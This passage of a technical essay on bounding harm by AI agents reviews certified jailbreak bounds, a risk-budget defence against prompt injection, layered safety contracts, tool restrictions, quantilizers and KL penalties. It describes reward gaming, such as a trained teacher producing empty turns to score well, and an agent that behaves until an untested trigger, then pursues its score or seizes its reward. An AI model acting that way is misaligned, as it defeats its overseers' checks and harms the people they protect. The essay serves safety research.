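| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

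The best certificate allows harm in up to 45% of attacked five-turn conversations and 68% of ten-turn ones, so a company that wants to keep leaks below one in 1,000 tasks could not use it. The observed harm rates all lie below the certified limits, which is reassuring but would also happen if the attack were milder than the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that because their attack followed fixed templates, it is weaker than the adaptive attack it imitates.

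The certified figures also depend on assumptions that the experiment did not meet. The theorem requires the worst case in each cluster, which Liu and colleagues estimated from 100 samples per cluster. Even if all 100 samples were safe, that would be consistent with an average hazard of 3% per turn, or 26% over ten turns, and the worst case could be higher. The clusters come from 500 harmless conversations, and each cluster's boundary contains only 90% of its members, so an attacked conversation could easily fall outside all of them. The certificate covers edits of up to five characters, so it does not cover rewording a request. The default judge checks for refusal phrases and a list of dangerous keywords.

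Part of the reported improvement over $p^k$ is also an error. Liu and colleagues define $\beta$ as the lowest chance that a turn is safe and keeps most of the conversation's distance from the unsafe region. They prove a bound of $\beta^k$ and present it as better than $p^k$ when $\beta$ is larger than $p$, which is impossible because every turn that counts towards $\beta$ is a safe turn. Their final formula multiplies the cluster bound by an extra factor of $\beta$ for each move between clusters, so it cannot exceed the cluster bound either. Yet for Llama-2-7B over five turns they report 0.36 for the final formula and 0.34 for the cluster bound alone. These differences are small, and the plain $p^k$ bound for GPT-4o is 0.44 over five turns and 0.20 over ten, so the practical conclusion would be the same.

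### A risk budget

Instead of proving in advance that every prefix is safe, a program could watch the agent and stop it before the risk gets too high. Suppose that before each call the program calculates an estimate $\hat\lambda_t$ of the chance of a leak, and allows the call only if the estimates so far, including this one, add up to no more than a budget $B$. The trajectory rate is the expected sum of the true hazards at the calls the agent makes before any leak. If no estimate is ever too low, then

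$$R=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \lambda_t\right]\le\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\hat\lambda_t\right]\le B.$$

This bound holds regardless of how long the task is or how strongly the calls depend on one another. The agent can make many safe calls or a few risky ones before reaching its risk limit.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, built a system with a shared budget of this kind, but the budget limits a score rather than a probability. Fixed rules score each tool call by the tool's name, whether the call sends or deletes something, whether it contains personal data and whether it goes outside the organisation. A language model adds its own assessment. Before each step, the system samples 200 possible outputs for the agent's chosen action, scores them, and takes a weighted average of the worst (highest) 5% of scores. The step goes ahead if this average is no higher than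 the remaining budget, and the task then ends if the two are equal. If the average is higher, the system rejects the step and asks for a different action. After repeated failures (three, in the paper's example), it gives a safe standard reply and stops.

Across GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and two large open models, the system reduced the success rate of malicious instructions in the user's request from 76.9% without a defence to 45.2%. For instructions hidden in the results of tool calls, the rate fell from 48.6% to 29.7%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the attack success rate for GPT-4o fell from 47.5% to 3.9%. With the checks, the agents used 2.34 times as much computing.

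The 45% attack success rate shows that harm can be common even when the agent stays within the budget. A harmful action can pass if its score is low enough. The scoring rules also do not adjust for task length. By the rules alone, reading a harmless file adds 0.4, so 50 such reads would use up the budget of 20 and end the task halfway through the office agent's 100 calls. An outside email sent with a tool called "send_email" would add at least 39, even if its content was harmless. The language model's score can change these totals, but they have no established relation to the probability of a leak.

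The experiments also don't show that sharing one budget across steps is better than checking each step separately. When Pan and colleagues removed the budget, Llama 3 70B's attack success rate returned to 87.75%, the same as with no defence, so that comparison shows only the value of having a check.

When the paper tested the effect of scoring errors by randomly changing 10% of the scores, the average attack success rate rose only from 45.15% to 45.61%. But random errors partly cancel when the system averages over many samples, while a scorer's real mistakes are likely to repeat. A scorer that rates a file called "summary" as harmless will do so in all 200 samples. The paper also reports a false-negative rate of 3.93% and a false-positive rate of 36.68% on AgentDojo, but these are just the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks the agent failed, so they provide no separate evidence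 about the scorer.

A budget in true probabilities would have the same weakness. Suppose the office agent has a budget of 1 in 1,000, and the program rates every call at 1 in a million because it fails to detect the wrong address in the agent's notes. A hundred calls then use only a tenth of the budget, so the program never intervenes, and 3.5% of tasks still leak. Sampling possible outcomes before each call would usually miss rare leaks too. If a call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, 200 samples have only an 18% chance of including a leak.

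### Guarantees in layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the problem among three layers of checks. In its example, a carer asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot has observed its surroundings. The operational layer checks whether the robot is certified for current conditions, and blocks entry to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls speed and force while the robot moves. Each layer has a contract stating that if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with at least a given probability. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

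Let $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ be the chances that the three guarantees hold. The run is safe if all three hold, so

$$\Pr(\text{safe})=p_U\cdot p_{O\mid U}\cdot p_{F\mid U,O}\;\ge\;p_U+p_O+p_F-2,$$

where $p_{O\mid U}$ is the chance that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee does. The lower limit on the right is the union bound again. If each layer fails in 1 run in 1,000, at most 3 runs in 1,000 are unsafe, whatever the dependence between the failures. The failure rates add up because the layers do different jobs. The office company's mail filter is different, because a leak gets out only if the agent and the filter both fail.

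Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter lower limit, but it is wrong because it adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, for every pair. Suppose three layers use the same language model, and all three fail in 1% of runs while none fails in the rest. The formula gives $0.97+0.03=1$, which would guarantee perfect safety, although 1% of runs are unsafe. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid limit, which here is the correct 99%. The mistake matters because checks that depend on one model can be expected to fail together.

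Finding the probabilities is harder. Bensalem and colleagues name three open problems. First, standard statistical guarantees assume independent data, but each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it. Second, conditions drift after release, and a contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. Third, agents that work together can mislead one another without any single message looking malicious. A company would also have to redo every estimate whenever it changed the model. Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as a target for certification and do not claim that anyone can issue such certificates yet.

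### Taking the capability away

Their operational layer also sets which tools the agent may use and how many steps it may take before a checkpoint. These controls can provide a bound without any estimate of the model's behaviour. If the company's mail server blocks every message from the agent to an outside address, the agent cannot email customer records to a stranger, however often it tries. The company only has to trust the mail server, which is ordinary software that engineers can inspect. The server must check each address on a mailing list, or the corrupted list would still cause leaks.

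The bound covers only the route that the company closed. The agent could still share a folder or paste records into a web form, so the company has to list every way data could leave. The company also loses the benefits of any capability it removes, and an office agent that can't write to suppliers is much less useful. A looser restriction may achieve little. In Pan and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, a defence called Progent, which limits agents to the tool calls a policy allows, reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o only from 47.5% to 46.5%. Presumably most of the attacks used calls that the policy permitted.

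### Picking from the best tenth

The remaining approach starts from behaviour that someone has already measured. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to systems that maximise a score. MIRI's announcement of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the base distribution (the best tenth if $q=0.1$).

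In the definition given by Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, an action that the base distribution $D$ chooses with probability $D(a)$ has probability $D(a)/q$ if it is in the best fraction, less if it lies on the boundary, and zero otherwise. The quantilizer $Q$ is therefore never more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base to choose any action. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm an action does, then

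$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

With $q=0.1$, a base rate of 1 in a million becomes at most 1 in 100,000. The proof assumes nothing about the score, so the bound holds even if the score rewards exactly the harmful actions. In that case every harmful action is in the best tenth, and the rate equals the bound. Taylor also showed that, in the worst case, no other strategy that stays within the same factor of the base does better.

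The company still has to measure the base rate. If 300,000 clean runs bound the base agent's rate of harm below 1 in 100,000, they bound the quantilizer's rate only below 1 in 10,000. To bound the quantilizer's rate below 1 in 100,000, the company needs 3 million clean runs. Choosing a smaller $q$ raises the score but weakens the bound. If the quantilizer picks from the best millionth, a base rate of 1 in a million gives no useful bound.

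Real systems also only approximate the quantilizer in the proof, because a program that learns from a few hundred demonstrations has neither the exact base distribution nor its exact best tenth. Carey trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, with scores that reward the wrong thing. They did better by the true score than agents trained to maximise the faulty one. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one task and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

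### One choice or many

For an agent, a great deal depends on what the quantilizer chooses between. If it makes a single choice among whole trajectories, every trajectory becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely, and so does harm. If it makes a new choice at each of $T$ steps, the factor can apply every time:

$$R_{\text{one choice}}\le\frac{R_{\text{base}}}{q},\qquad R_{T\text{ choices}}\le\frac{R_{\text{base}}}{q^{T}}.$$

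With $q=0.1$ and a base rate of 1 in a million, the formula gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 after one choice. After ten choices, it gives 10,000, which is useless as a bound because a probability is never more than 1.

The worst case can happen. Suppose a leak requires choosing the dangerous option at six decisions in a row, and the base agent chooses it 1 time in 10 at each, so it leaks in 1 task in a million. If the dangerous option also scores highest every time, a quantilizer that picks from the best tenth at each decision leaks in every task. To keep the total factor at 10 over 100 calls, the quantilizer would have to pick from the best 97.7% of options at each call, so it would barely select for score.

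A simple way to make one choice is to let the base agent produce ten complete trajectories and carry out the one with the highest score. That trajectory can be harmful only if at least one of the ten is, so the rate is at most ten times the base rate. But the office agent can't finish a real task ten times and keep the best attempt, because it would have sent ten sets of emails. It would have to make its attempts in a simulator and then repeat the best one in reality, where a supplier might not reply as the simulated one did.

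Carey treats a many-step task as a single choice among policies, which are complete rules for how to act. Everitt and colleagues point out that if one faulty state gives a very high reward and can be reached in many ways, most of the highest-scoring policies may pass through it. Picking among them at random then only changes how the agent reaches that state. In terms of the bound, harm may already be common in the base distribution over policies. They propose choosing among policies that get their rewards from different states, but describe the method as unsuitable for practical use.

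In their small experiment, quantilizers earned much more when good options were plentiful. An agent moves around a grid that has one or more squares worth 0.9 and one faulty square that appears to be the best but is worth nothing. With four good squares, quantilizers earned an average true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on how selective they were, compared with 0.009 for an ordinary learner. With one good square, the quantilizers earned between 0.05 and 0.38.

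### Close to an imitation of someone trustworthy

Developers of language models more often limit average closeness. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the model for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a base model that has learned to predict human text. For a given divergence this is much weaker protection than a quantilizer, because it puts no cap on individual trajectories. If the total divergence over a run is at most $b$ nats and the base rate is $R$, the new rate $r$ only has to satisfy

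$$r\ln\frac{r}{R}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-R}\;\le\;b.$$

A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ has a divergence of at most 2.3 nats and raises a 1 in a million probability of harm to at most 1 in 100,000. Another agent with the same divergence could do harm in about 20% of its runs if the divergence came entirely from making harm more likely and the other 80% of runs were almost unchanged. With 10 nats, it could do harm in 76% of runs, and with 13.8 nats, in all of them.

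*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem. The base model only imitates people, and an agent can be close to the imitation without being close to the people. Suppose a trusted employee never leaks, and a model trained on the employee's work leaks 1 time in a million because its training data cannot rule leaks out. The employee's divergence from the model is about a millionth of a nat. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the employee, because the agent sometimes leaks and the employee never does.

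Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of how the trusted person behaves, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Suppose one explanation fits the data, and some simple event has never happened, such as the first email in Icelandic. A second explanation makes the same predictions until the event, but predicts that afterward the person will pursue some score as effectively as possible. It fits the data equally well, because the event has never occurred. If its program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first explanation's weight.

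Doing this for every explanation shows that, once the event happens, the imitator $\xi$ gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the score-pursuing policy $\pi$ gives it. The divergence is therefore at most

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta\ \text{bits},\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the score, $E$ is the new event and $d$ is a constant. The number $v\xi$ combines the score to beat with the probability of the history so far. The formula does not include the trusted person's real behaviour. Its total applies only once, after the event, however long the agent then pursues its score. This is the agent from the start of the section, which behaves perfectly until something untested happens, and the ideal imitator has to treat it as possible.

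More training data helps surprisingly little. It helps only by covering more simple events, so that the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Their theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build. It shows that a high-scoring policy exists close to the imitator, which is dangerous only if scoring that highly requires doing harm. They argue that this is plausible for a capable agent that could seize control of its own reward.

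In one experiment, Mixtral, an open language model, wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The teacher was then trained to make the student's replies sound positive, with a limit on the total divergence over 256 tokens. With a limit of 20 nats, less than 0.1 per token, the teacher learned to produce empty turns. The student's replies were then empty too, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Empty turns added a lot to the divergence for the first few turns but almost nothing after that, because after several empty turns a model is likely to produce more. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher's turns were empty part of the time.

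A budget of 10 nats can make any behaviour certain if the base model shows it at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the trained teacher was probably further from human behaviour than from the base model. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. A developer who reports only divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour. In transcript comparisons, another model rated the original teacher above the teacher trained with a 20-nat budget 88.7% of the time.

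The experiment used a handful of training runs, and the resulting behaviour was rude but not dangerous. It also did not test whether the highest-scoring behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem requires. But it shows that a predictive model makes simple, inhuman behaviour easy for an optimiser to reach.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that is pessimistic about what the trusted person might do. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help instead of acting. If the correct explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person would, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the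 person. If the person would never leak, the agent can't leak either, because any chance of leaking would make its divergence from the person infinite.

A suitable setting keeps the correct explanation in the set with any chosen probability below 1, provided it was among the original candidates. The agent also needs help less and less often. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all leave out the same possibility.
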